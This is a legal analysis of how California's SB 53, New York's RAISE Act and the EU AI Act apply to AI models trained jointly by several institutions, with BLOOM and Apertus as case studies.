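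The University of California could also argue that SB 53 does not apply to it, because the state constitution gives it considerable independence from the Legislature. But it is still subject to some general public safety laws, and a law about catastrophic risk could be one of them. Unlike New York's RAISE Act, SB 53 has no exemption for universities, and its findings praise the state's "public and private universities" without suggesting that either should be left out. SB 1047 would probably have excluded public universities, because its definition of "person" referred to any other *nongovernmental* organisation, but whether SB 53 excludes them is an open question.

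A state generally cannot regulate the federal government without the consent of Congress, but private companies and universities run most national laboratories under federal contract. The University of California, for example, manages Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Such a contractor can be a person under SB 53, but if the act "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's federal contract, the contract prevails.

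If two of the ten institutions turned out not to be persons, the model would still be a frontier model, because every operation counts toward the threshold regardless of who performed it. The only change would be that fewer parties could owe the duties.

### Does a donor use the compute it gives away?

A foundation that lends processors to the ten institutions does not use them in the ordinary sense. The law also requires the use to be "to train the frontier model" and, separately, the person to have trained the model or initiated its training. A donor with no other role in the project meets neither condition, even if it supplied every processor.

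Suppose one of the ten supplied 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations and the other nine supplied 10²⁴ each, again for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. The largest member would be a frontier developer even on the literal reading if it ran its own cluster as a partner in the training, but it would probably have no duties if it only lent the cluster to the coordinator.

Donors that also help direct the project are harder to classify. A foundation that announces it will pay for an open medical model, chooses an institute to build it and sets the timetable could be said to have initiated the training. SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU rule for a party that has a model developed, so this would depend on how broadly a court read "initiated". The foundation would also have to have used the computing power, which is easier to argue if it rented the processors itself and controlled what ran on them.

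SB 1047 would have regulated suppliers of computing power separately from developers, which suggests that its drafters saw them as different parties. Anyone who operated a large computing cluster would have had to identify customers that used enough computing power to train a covered model, ask whether they intended to train one, keep records for seven years and be able to shut the training down. These duties would not have covered home computers linked over the internet, because the bill's definition of a cluster required data-centre connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. SB 53 has no duties for suppliers.

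### What the duties are

Some duties apply to every frontier developer. Others apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes | Yes |
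| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Not silence or retaliate against covered employees, and tell them their rights | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year | No | Yes |
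| Add summaries of risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators to the transparency report | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees | No | Yes |
| Face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

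A coordinator could write the basic transparency report in an afternoon. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. The institutions can exchange unfinished weights without publishing a report, because giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment.

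Uploading finished weights to a public repository counts as deployment, but the duty to publish a transparency report applies only to a frontier developer that deploys the model. If a volunteer who is not a frontier developer leaks the weights, neither the volunteer nor the institutions would have to publish one at that point. The leak would be a reportable incident if it resulted in death or bodily injury, but an institution could find it hard to discover such an incident once thousands of people were running copies.

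SB 53's incident reporting is narrow even for well-resourced companies. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener considered this a mistake. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. If ten institutions share a training run, the evidence may be spread among them, and SB 53 does not require the other nine to give theirs to the coordinator.

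SB 53 imposes duties on small frontier developers but no civil penalty for breaking them. A small developer could still be sued over its treatment of a whistleblower, and a court could order it to stop that treatment and pay the employee's legal fees. Prosecutors might also be able to sue under California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. It is less certain that a non-profit research project counts as a business under that law.

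### A small entity with rich members

Suppose the ten institutions each have $2 billion in annual revenue and create a non-profit corporation with no income to train the model. The corporation might not be a large frontier developer, even though its members' combined revenue is $20 billion, forty times the threshold.

An affiliate is a person that directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. If each institution appoints one of ten directors, none of them controls the corporation alone, so their revenue is not counted. If one institution could appoint six directors, it would very likely be an affiliate, and its $2 billion in revenue would make the corporation a large frontier developer. The revenue of that institution's other subsidiaries would count too.

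SB 53 does not define control. The Attorney General could argue that the ten institutions control the corporation jointly, particularly if they have agreed in advance how their directors will vote. But ordinary membership is not control, and a consortium with properly independent directors would have a good defence.

Whether any penalties apply can therefore depend on who the frontier developer is. If it is the coordinator, its own $2 billion in revenue makes it a large frontier developer, which can face civil penalties, whereas the new corporation would have only the basic duties and face no civil penalties. This gives rich partners a reason to train through a separate body, even if they would have created one anyway for administrative reasons.

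According to the 2024 analysis, SB 1047 would have told courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold defendants jointly liable if affiliated companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability. SB 53 has no similar provision, though courts can sometimes disregard a sham corporation's separate legal status under general company law.

Donated computing power might also count as revenue. SB 53 does not define "gross revenues", and non-profit accounts often record gifts in kind as revenue. A corporation that received $600 million worth of processor time in one year could be a large frontier developer the next, even if it never had much cash. Because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a new entity could finish training and release its model before the gift affected its status.

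The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, warned that thresholds based on the developer's properties, like this one, "may inadvertently ignore key players". The committee's 2025 analysis quotes this warning, with the Chinese company DeepSeek as the example. The warning applies even more strongly to a well-funded consortium, because its resources never appear in its own accounts.

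### Volunteers and whistleblowers

Volunteers are very unlikely to be covered employees. SB 53 defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An unpaid contributor who tests the model for dangerous behaviour may do this work, but normally has no employer in the project.

An earlier version of SB 53 protected contractors as well as employees, but late amendments removed contractors. The committee noted that this left outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) without protection. Because the Legislature deliberately left out paid outsiders, it would be difficult to argue that the law protects unpaid ones.

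Researchers employed by the ten institutions are in a better position. A covered employee must be an employee, but the definition does not say that the frontier developer must be the employer. If the coordinator is the frontier developer, SB 53 arguably prohibits it from punishing another university's safety researcher for reporting a danger to the Attorney General, for example by removing the researcher from the project. The researcher's own university would have no such duty under SB 53 unless it was also a frontier developer, although California's general whistleblower law might apply.

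A volunteer can still report a critical safety incident to the state, because the reporting system is open to the public. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from frontier developers but may choose whether to review reports from anyone else.

### The review due by January 2027

The California Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, and its recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. They will not change the law by themselves, since only the Legislature can amend the definitions. Under the act, the department must consider:

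- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether a person can tell in advance that the law will apply;
- how simple it is to decide who and what the law covers;
- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The current definition does poorly on the last three points for shared runs. A member of the consortium cannot know before training whether it will be a frontier developer, because that depends on an unresolved question of law. In a run that strangers can join, the total compute may also be unknown in advance. An outsider might estimate the model's total compute from its parameter and training token counts, but could not calculate each member's share without the project's records. Adding words such as "alone or together with others" to the compute condition would remove much of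 the doubt, though the Legislature would still have to decide whether every member or only the coordinator should have the duties.

On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited comments on each of the three definitions until 1 June 2026 and said it might publish the comments. The page showed no comments or draft recommendations while the consultation was open. The entry in the State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed nothing filed as of August.

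### Is 10²⁶ still the frontier?

The compute threshold itself may need to change. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

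*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. SB 53 also counts this training, so the figure can be compared with California's threshold. A reply to the post points out that the word "most" still allows for Anthropic's largest models to have used more compute. Anthropic would remain a frontier developer if even one of its models passed the threshold, but SB 53 would not require it to publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold, however capable.

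Under earlier forecasts, many models would have crossed the threshold by now. The law firm Crowell & Moring's guide, *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*, quotes a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Kaplan's figures come from only one company, but they give reason to doubt projections based on outside estimates of training compute. They also mean that a consortium with methods as efficient as Anthropic's could build a frontier-level model without any member becoming a frontier developer, whichever reading of the definition is right.

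A lower threshold would be controversial. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed safety threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. He argued that it would burden smaller developers and said the leading models were at roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times higher. Kaplan's account suggests that many models at or near the frontier are much closer to the proposed threshold.

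Under the literal reading, none of the ten institutions is a frontier developer today. If California adopted a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, all ten would be, because each supplied 1.1 × 10²⁵. But if a hundred institutions had supplied 1.1 × 10²⁴ each, the total would be the same and none of them would pass the new threshold.

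## New York's RAISE Act: the university exemption and mixed consortia

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines a frontier developer in the same words as SB 53, but it defines "person" broadly enough to include a group without a legal entity, so the ten institutions that might escape California's law would have a much weaker case for escaping New York's. New York also exempts some universities, which creates new problems when an exempt university trains a model with partners that are not exempt.

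Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its replacement, bill S 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), on 27 March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments addressed Hochul's concerns by aligning the act with California's.

### The same definition, with a broader "person"

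Section 1420(8) keeps California's words "initiated the training of" and its test of the computing power that the person has used or intends to use. The only difference from the California definition, as AGORA reproduces it, is the cross-reference to the definition of a frontier model. The definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and an affiliate also match California's.

As in California, the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue only separates large frontier developers from smaller ones, which have lighter duties. Short summaries can mislead on this point, as when Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) describes the act as covering companies with revenue above that amount.

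Section 1420(14) of the RAISE Act defines "person" to include joint ventures, associations and "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". California's vetoed SB 1047 had similar wording, which SB 53 omits. In New York, the ten institutions could together count as one person. That person would have trained the model using all 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, so it would meet the compute test even though no member does.

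The group would then have the duties, but the act does not specify which member must perform them. Under New York law, plaintiffs generally sue an unincorporated association through its president or treasurer, and a loose research group may have neither. Ten institutions with a signed research agreement are almost certainly "acting in concert", but it is unclear whether strangers who merely run the same software are.

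The group's revenue is also open to dispute. The Attorney General could argue that the members' revenues count together because a group is nothing more than its members. The members could reply, as in California, that none of them controls the project. If they were right, the Attorney General could not seek civil penalties from the group.

The two laws also differ in several other ways that matter to a joint project:

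| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| "Person" | Not defined | Includes groups acting in concert |
| Universities | No exemption | Exempts academic research by universities in New York |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Statement of the developer's identity and owners | Not required | Required from large frontier developers |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
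| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None |

### Which universities are exempt?

Section 1426 exempts "accredited colleges and universities in New York state", but only to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. Columbia could therefore rely on the exemption, but Stanford could not. The 2025 version covered any accredited college or university doing academic research, regardless of location.

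The act does not define "academic research". Training a model to study how it learns, and publishing the results, fits well within the ordinary meaning. A university has a weaker claim to the exemption when it trains a model under contract for a company's product, even if the same professors do the work. The words "to the extent" allow one university to be exempt for one project and covered for another.

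Public universities such as the University of California could also argue that they fall outside the act even without the exemption, because the act's definition of "person" seems to cover only nongovernmental bodies. SB 1047's wording would have supported the same argument. But the exemption does not distinguish between public and private universities, which suggests that the Legislature did not assume public ones were already outside it.

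The act also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed computing project for research. The exemption depends on definitions in Public.Law's *N.Y. Economic Development Law Section 361*, where the "consortium" is the non-profit corporation that builds and manages a state-owned computing institute at the University at Buffalo. The exemption covers both the corporation and the institute, and it is not limited to academic research.

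However, the exemption does not cover every member of Empire AI or every user of its machines. Central New York Business Journal's *New state budget includes funding for the Empire AI consortium* lists seven founding institutions. Six are universities or university systems, and the seventh is the Flatiron Institute, a private research institute. Flatiron is neither a university nor the exempt corporation. If it trained a frontier model on Empire AI's processors, it would have to argue that the corporation trained the model to claim the exemption, which would be difficult if the corporation only supplied the machines.

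### A university, a non-profit and a company

Suppose a New York university, a non-profit laboratory and a company train a model together. The university contributes 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the non-profit 2 × 10²⁵ and the company 7 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶. The company has $2 billion in annual revenue and the non-profit has $20 million.

The university is exempt if its part in the consortium is academic research. The non-profit and the company are not exempt, because the exemption applies to the university rather than to the model.

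The harder problem is how to count the university's computing power. The company could argue that, since "nothing in this article shall apply to" the university, the university cannot be part of the group that counts as a person. The other two members used only 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold, so on this view nobody would have any duties.

The better reading is that the exemption removes the university's duties, but every operation still counts toward the threshold, as in California, so the model is still a frontier model. Under the company's reading, partners could also avoid the act by having a university do the last part of the training. But the act does not explain how an exempt member affects a group, so the company's argument could still succeed.

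Much also depends on who directs the run. If the company does, it is the strongest candidate for frontier developer in its own right, provided that coordinating the run counts as "using" the whole pool. Its revenue would then make it a large frontier developer, with the full duties and possible penalties. If the university directs the run, it is the obvious candidate but is exempt, so a regulator would have to rely on the group reading to reach the other two.

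The company could not rely on any of these arguments if it supplied more than 10²⁶ operations itself, because it would be a frontier developer even on the narrowest reading.

Section 1427 preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that another person may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. This could help a company that is sued after its university partner's negligence let someone steal the weights, but it would not excuse the company from publishing its own documents.

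### If the university transfers its rights

Universities often license or sell what their researchers make. Suppose the New York university trains a frontier model alone, as academic research, and later sells all its rights to the company. Under the amended act, the purchase does not make the company the model's frontier developer, because the company neither trained the model nor initiated its training.

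Under the 2025 version of the act, if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none, the recipient became the developer and took on the duties. S 8828 repealed that rule without replacing it. The old rule would not have covered ordinary open releases, because a developer that publishes weights under an open licence usually keeps its copyright.

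The transfer may instead weaken the university's exemption. Giving the company the model for its own use counts as deployment, so the university would have to issue a transparency report unless it is exempt. To keep the exemption, it would have to show that the sale was still part of its academic research. If it succeeded, the company could use the model commercially while no frontier developer of the model was subject to the act.

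The company could become a frontier developer by training the model further. It would clearly qualify if its own training used more than 10²⁶ operations. If it used fewer, it could make the same arguments that a company fine-tuning somebody else's model could make in California.

Two other parts of the act mention owners or operators, but neither clearly closes the gap. A large frontier developer must renew its disclosure statement when ownership of the model changes, but that requirement does not make the buyer a developer. The office that administers the act can also penalise "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a required disclosure. However, the act never defines "large frontier model" and requires disclosures only from large frontier developers, so someone who only bought the model would have a good defence.

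A transfer changes less in the three-party project because the company's status depends on its part in the training. Buying out the university would neither create nor remove the company's duties.

### How partners could have split the old spending test

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) used a quite different developer test. A "large developer" had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing power for training such models. An ordinary frontier model had to use more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. The act based the cost of the final training run on average US cloud prices at the start of training, so a party with unusually cheap machines could not report a lower figure.

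Suppose three partners trained a model that cost $120 million on this measure, and each paid $40 million. The model's total cost would exceed the $100 million threshold, but no partner's spending would. If the same partners trained two more models on the same terms, each would have spent $120 million in total and would become a large developer after the third.

The 2025 version already defined "person" to include groups acting in concert, so the Attorney General could have argued that the three had together spent $120 million on the first model. Splitting the cost would have worked best for partners who cooperated too loosely to count as acting in concert.

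Donations also created a problem. If a foundation paid $120 million for processors and lent them to a laboratory that used them to train a model, the laboratory had arguably spent nothing, and the foundation had not trained anything. A court might have treated the laboratory as spending the market value of the gift, but the text did not require this. The amended act avoids the problem by counting operations instead of money.

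Like SB 1047, the older test also lacked the words "initiated the training of", which would have helped a coordinator that owned no machines.

### When is a run in New York?

The act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". The words "in part" make this requirement easy to meet. If a university in Buffalo runs a hundredth of the machines in a training run, the model is partly developed in New York, even if the coordinator is in Texas and every other machine is in Europe.

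Avoiding New York machines would not keep a model outside the Act if the model were available in the state. A chatbot that New Yorkers can use is at least partly deployed there. Even if the coordinator blocked New York users, someone might download the weights elsewhere and run them in Manhattan. The model would then be operating in New York, and the clause does not require the developer to be the operator.

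When a model is trained over the internet, a stranger's machine in New York could therefore bring it within the act without the coordinator knowing. This matters little for a model that its makers plan to publish worldwide, since New Yorkers would use it anyway. It matters more for a private model, which might have no other connection to the state. New York courts would still need jurisdiction over the developer, and a distant coordinator could argue that one volunteer's machine is not enough of a connection.

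### What the new office could settle

An office within the New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, administers the act. The office can "adopt rules and regulations to implement the provisions of this article", so it could publish a rule on how to count operations in a shared training run, or let a group name one member to file its documents. But it could not rewrite the act's definition of a frontier developer, and a rule that made every compute donor a frontier developer would be open to challenge in court. California has no agency with a comparable power over SB 53.

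Disclosure statements may force some consortia to identify a developer sooner. A large frontier developer must have a current statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and must renew it at least every two years. The statement identifies the developer and lists its trading names, addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. If ten institutions trained a model through a privately held company they owned equally, the statement would list all ten, but a non-profit corporation normally has no owners to list.

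The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, but a filing is only the developer's own account of its status. A group could register one member and still be wrong about who the legal developer is. Small developers do not file, so the office may learn nothing about a consortium whose members all believe they are below the revenue threshold.

A large frontier developer that fails to file, or to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day and must pay any assessment it owes. These assessments divide the office's running costs among large frontier developers. A consortium that counts as one person would presumably pay one share, whereas three members that each qualify separately would pay three shares.

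The office is still new. Spangler (2026) reported its first full-time hire in September (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). From 2028, the office must report each year to the governor and legislative leaders and include any changes to the act that it recommends.

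A proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" could bring change sooner. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for independent audits, closer scrutiny of model development and possible limits on the computing resources that AI companies use.

### Federal action against state laws

A week before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, President Donald Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in April 2026 that both the amended act and SB 53 could conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation.

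An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. To displace the RAISE Act or SB 53, the federal government would need an Act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. New York's preparations in November show that state officials expected the RAISE Act to take effect on time, but it is uncertain whether it would survive a federal challenge. The same is true of SB 53, which has been in effect since January 2026.

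The RAISE Act allows for federal rules on one subject, incident reporting. The office may designate federal standards that are at least as strict as New York's, and a developer that follows them meets the state's reporting duty. The developer must still publish its transparency report and, if it is large, file its disclosure statement.

A federal law could also bring back the problem of divided spending. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a bill dated 22 July, would provide for licensed outside bodies to assess "very large" frontier developers. It defines "AI-related development expenditures" as money paid or incurred for work such as developing, training and evaluating AI. If the law used a spending threshold to decide who was "very large", partners could each stay below it while their joint project exceeded it, unless the law added their spending together.

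## BLOOM and Apertus: models made by groups of research institutions

BLOOM and Apertus are language models that groups of research institutions trained on public supercomputers and then gave away. An international workshop that has since ended released BLOOM in 2022, while two Swiss universities released Apertus in September 2025 and are still releasing new versions. Training each model took far less than 10²⁶ operations, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not apply to them, regardless of New York's university exemption. Both are large enough to fall under the EU AI Act, but only Apertus has an obvious party to carry out a provider's duties.

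### How BigScience made BLOOM

The BigScience project began in early 2021, when Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public repository of AI models, talked to staff of the two French public bodies behind the Jean Zay supercomputer. According to BigScience's *Short history*, researchers from Hugging Face and from French universities and companies joined, and in February 2021 the group applied for 5 million hours of computing time. It then invited researchers from other countries. Once the project had more than 200 participants, the organisers decided to run it as a one-year research workshop, which they considered an inclusive and flexible structure.

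Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that over 1,200 people from 38 countries eventually registered with the project, and that hundreds of them contributed directly to something it released. Thirty working groups shared the work, and each group's chairs organised its part. BigScience's *Organization* also lists a steering committee and an organisation committee.

The public body GENCI owns Jean Zay, and IDRIS, a computing centre of the French research agency CNRS, runs it. They donated the computing power through a public grant, but they were more involved than compute donors usually are. BigScience's *Founding members* lists both among the groups that helped write the application, and Le Scao and colleagues credit staff from both for engineering work.

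Most participants never had access to the supercomputer. BigScience explained in *On the collaborative task and the compute facilities usage* that only selected individuals could use it, after a background check by the French government that could take months. Hugging Face had filed the project "as the entity", so the supercomputer's administrators had to approve any extension of access. Hugging Face was therefore the formal applicant for the computing time, even though the project was open to anyone.

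Accounts differ on who was in charge of BLOOM's development. Le Scao and colleagues write that BigScience coordinated it. GENCI (2022) describes the working groups as "orchestrated by Hugging Face", and CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever* credits the company with launching BigScience. It would matter which description is right, because the European Commission usually treats a consortium's coordinator as the provider.

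### A workshop without a legal form

BigScience appears never to have had a legal form. Its own history describes it as a workshop and mentions no association, foundation or company. Its Hugging Face account has the label "non-profit", but that label does not make it a legal person.

The licence does not identify a single responsible party either. BigScience (2022) wrote it as an agreement between the user and "the participants of BigScience", who are collectively the licensor. Each contributor grants the user a copyright licence for the model. *BigScience RAIL License v1.0* (ScanCode LicenseDB) defines the licensor to include anyone who may have rights in the model or who distributes it. The licensor also reserves the right to restrict use of the model remotely if someone breaks the terms, but it is unclear who could exercise that right on behalf of 1,200 people.

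The BigScience Workshop account holds the weights, so the uploader was acting for the group. For example, Younes Belkada, whom Le Scao and colleagues list among the project's organisers, added the licence file to a smaller BLOOM model on 20 May 2022, according to its commit history. Publishing files in the group's name is unlikely to have made Belkada the provider.

### Does the AI Act cover BLOOM?

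BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and trained on 366 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training compute was:

C ≈ 6 × (1.76 × 10¹¹) × (3.66 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP

This is almost four times the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model. An estimate from the hardware is higher, at about 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. It assumes that each processor ran at 156 trillion operations per second, the speed reached in the fastest configuration, for all 1,082,990 processor hours of training. The true figure should be lower, since the processors did not run at top speed the whole time. Both estimates are far below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

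BigScience also released five smaller versions. The largest of these has 7.1 billion parameters and was trained on 341 billion tokens, which took about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. The duties therefore probably matter only for the full-size model.

It is less certain that BigScience placed BLOOM on the market in the legal sense, which requires a commercial activity. BigScience was a temporary research workshop that released one family of models for free, so it has a good argument that its activity was not commercial. The argument would be weaker if the provider were Hugging Face, a company whose business depends on people using open models. Who the provider is could therefore also determine whether any duties apply.

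The research exclusion is unlikely to help, because BigScience's licence also lets companies use the model in their products.

### Who would have to comply by August 2027?

If BLOOM is covered, its provider has until 2 August 2027, the deadline for older models, to comply. The European Commission's FAQ does not address a provider that no longer exists.

Hugging Face is the strongest candidate for provider among the organisations that still exist. It helped to start the project, applied for the computing time and, according to GENCI, directed the working groups. It also has staff who could write the documents. Hosting the weights does not strengthen the case that it is the provider. Its best argument against being the provider is that BLOOM was released under BigScience's name, whereas Article 3(3) requires a provider to release the model under its own name. Hugging Face could add that the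 working groups, which included many people from other institutions, did much of the design work.

BigScience fits the wording of the definition better. It developed the model and released it under its own name, and the Commission could argue that a workshop is an "other body". But the workshop no longer exists, so it cannot perform the duties. The contact address in the BLOOM paper belongs to a Google Groups mailing list, and nobody on the list has an obvious duty to reply to the Commission.

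The BigScience name has remained in some use since the workshop ended. It was in the title of a legal hackathon in March 2025, although the research institute Data & Society (2025) described BigScience in the past tense in its notes for the event. If a few former participants used the name, they would not necessarily be the same body that released BLOOM.

The AI Act has no rule that passes a defunct group's duties to its former members. For high-risk AI systems, it requires EU countries to decide how authorities can still get the documentation if a provider goes bankrupt or stops operating, but it has no equivalent rule for general-purpose models. The BigScience workshop also ended about three years before the duties began, so it may never have had any to pass on.

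The Commission could not easily pursue the participants instead. They are the licensor, but licensing a model is different from developing it and placing it on the market. A linguist who joined one working group for a few weeks did not meaningfully do either. GENCI and CNRS are easy to find and have money, but they did not release the model under their own names either.

Most likely, no one has an enforceable duty to comply. This would do little harm in BLOOM's case, because the model is old and its makers documented it unusually well. Le Scao and colleagues describe its architecture, training settings and data, which came from 498 datasets totalling 1.61 terabytes. A former organiser could write most of the required training summary from public sources. Hugging Face could too, but it might hesitate to publish a document that identifies it as the provider.

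### Does BLOOM's licence qualify as open-source?

BLOOM's licence probably does not count as open source. It is free of charge and allows people to modify and share the model, but it prohibits 13 kinds of use. Some of these prohibitions are narrow safety rules, such as the ban on exploiting minors. Others rule out whole fields, such as giving medical advice or interpreting medical results, and generating information for law enforcement, immigration or asylum decisions.

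The medical restriction is hard to describe as narrow, because it bars a hospital from using a fine-tuned BLOOM to help doctors interpret test results, however carefully the hospital tested the model. BigScience could still argue that all 13 restrictions are narrow safety restrictions of the kind the Commission accepts, since each targets a use that could hurt people. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, classifies the licence as "Proprietary Free" instead of open-source.

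BigScience released BLOOM's source code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. This would not qualify BLOOM for the exemption, which depends on the licence for the model itself.

If BigScience's licence restrictions on harmful uses disqualify BLOOM from the exemption, its provider would have to produce the full documentation. Changing the licence now would be difficult because every contributor with rights in the model might have to agree.

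### How the Swiss institutions made Apertus

Apertus is also a collaboration, but its group of makers is much smaller. EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, launched the Swiss AI Initiative in December 2023. More than ten academic institutions support the initiative, according to EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*.

The two universities supplied the project's leaders and most of its researchers. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists three project leads, two from EPFL and one from ETH Zurich. All 17 members of the core team belong to one or both of these universities. Other contributors came from institutions such as the University of Zurich and the University of Bern. Two advisers came from Vischer, a Swiss law firm, which may help explain why the project paid so much attention to the AI Act.

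The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) donated computing time on its Alps supercomputer through a grant. Its engineers also spent months making the training run stable. For instance, they worked around a fault in the processors' driver software and reserved spare machines so that training could restart quickly after a failure. This is more than a typical compute donor does, but the researchers still chose the design and the data. CSCS is also a unit of ETH Zurich, so the donor and one of the coordinators are legally part of the same institution.

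Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that training the larger Apertus model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The simple formula gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ for 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The table compares the main models from both projects, using the team's estimate for that model and the formula for the others.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
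| BLOOM, second-largest version | 7.1 billion | 341 billion | 1.4 × 10²² FLOP |
| BLOOM, full size | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Apertus, smaller version | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Apertus, larger version | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Both Apertus models are above the general-purpose threshold. The larger one used about two thirds of the compute that would make the Commission presume systemic risk.

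### What the Swiss team published

Apertus had no grace period because it came out on 2 September 2025, a month after the AI Act duties began. The team dated its training summary 1 September. The Swiss AI Initiative's Hugging Face page for the model, *Apertus-70B-2509*, has a section for the AI Act documents and gives an address for requests to remove personal data or copyrighted text. The team also published a document based on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

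AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus* (2026), an outside assessment, gave the summary 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, the highest scores of any summary in the lab's initial research. The main criticism was that the team could have described the types of training text more precisely.

The universities, CSCS and their partners have since released two more sets of models. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* announces a version that can process images and audio as well as text, and mentions Apertus Mini, a set of 16 smaller models. Apertus 1.5 reached the EU market on 14 July 2026.

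Its training summary scored much lower, at 54% for transparency. The AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) explains that the team reported using web crawlers but gave no details about them. The rest of the summary was about as good as the first one. A coordinator needs these details from whoever ran the crawlers, and even a well-organised project can fail to include them.

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Apertus 1.5, names the institute as the provider and gives a shared email address. To identify the provider, the Commission's template requires only a name and contact details. It has no space for a signature, and no individual signed the summary. The summary also states that the provider has not signed the code of practice, so the team's document about the code is not a formal commitment to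 follow it.

The summary does not name a representative in the EU, which a Swiss provider would normally need. The open-source exemption probably explains this. EPFL and its partners release Apertus under Apache 2.0, which does not restrict who may use the model or for what. Users are asked for contact information before they download the version 1.5 weights from the repository, but this is a minor obstacle and unlikely to disqualify the provider from the exemption.

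### Which Swiss institution is the provider?

Even this project does not use one name consistently. EPFL's announcement describes Apertus 1.5 as a release by EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS. The weights are in the Swiss AI Initiative's account, and the AI Accountability Lab lists the initiative as the provider of both versions. The team's own summary of version 1.5 names the Swiss National AI Institute.

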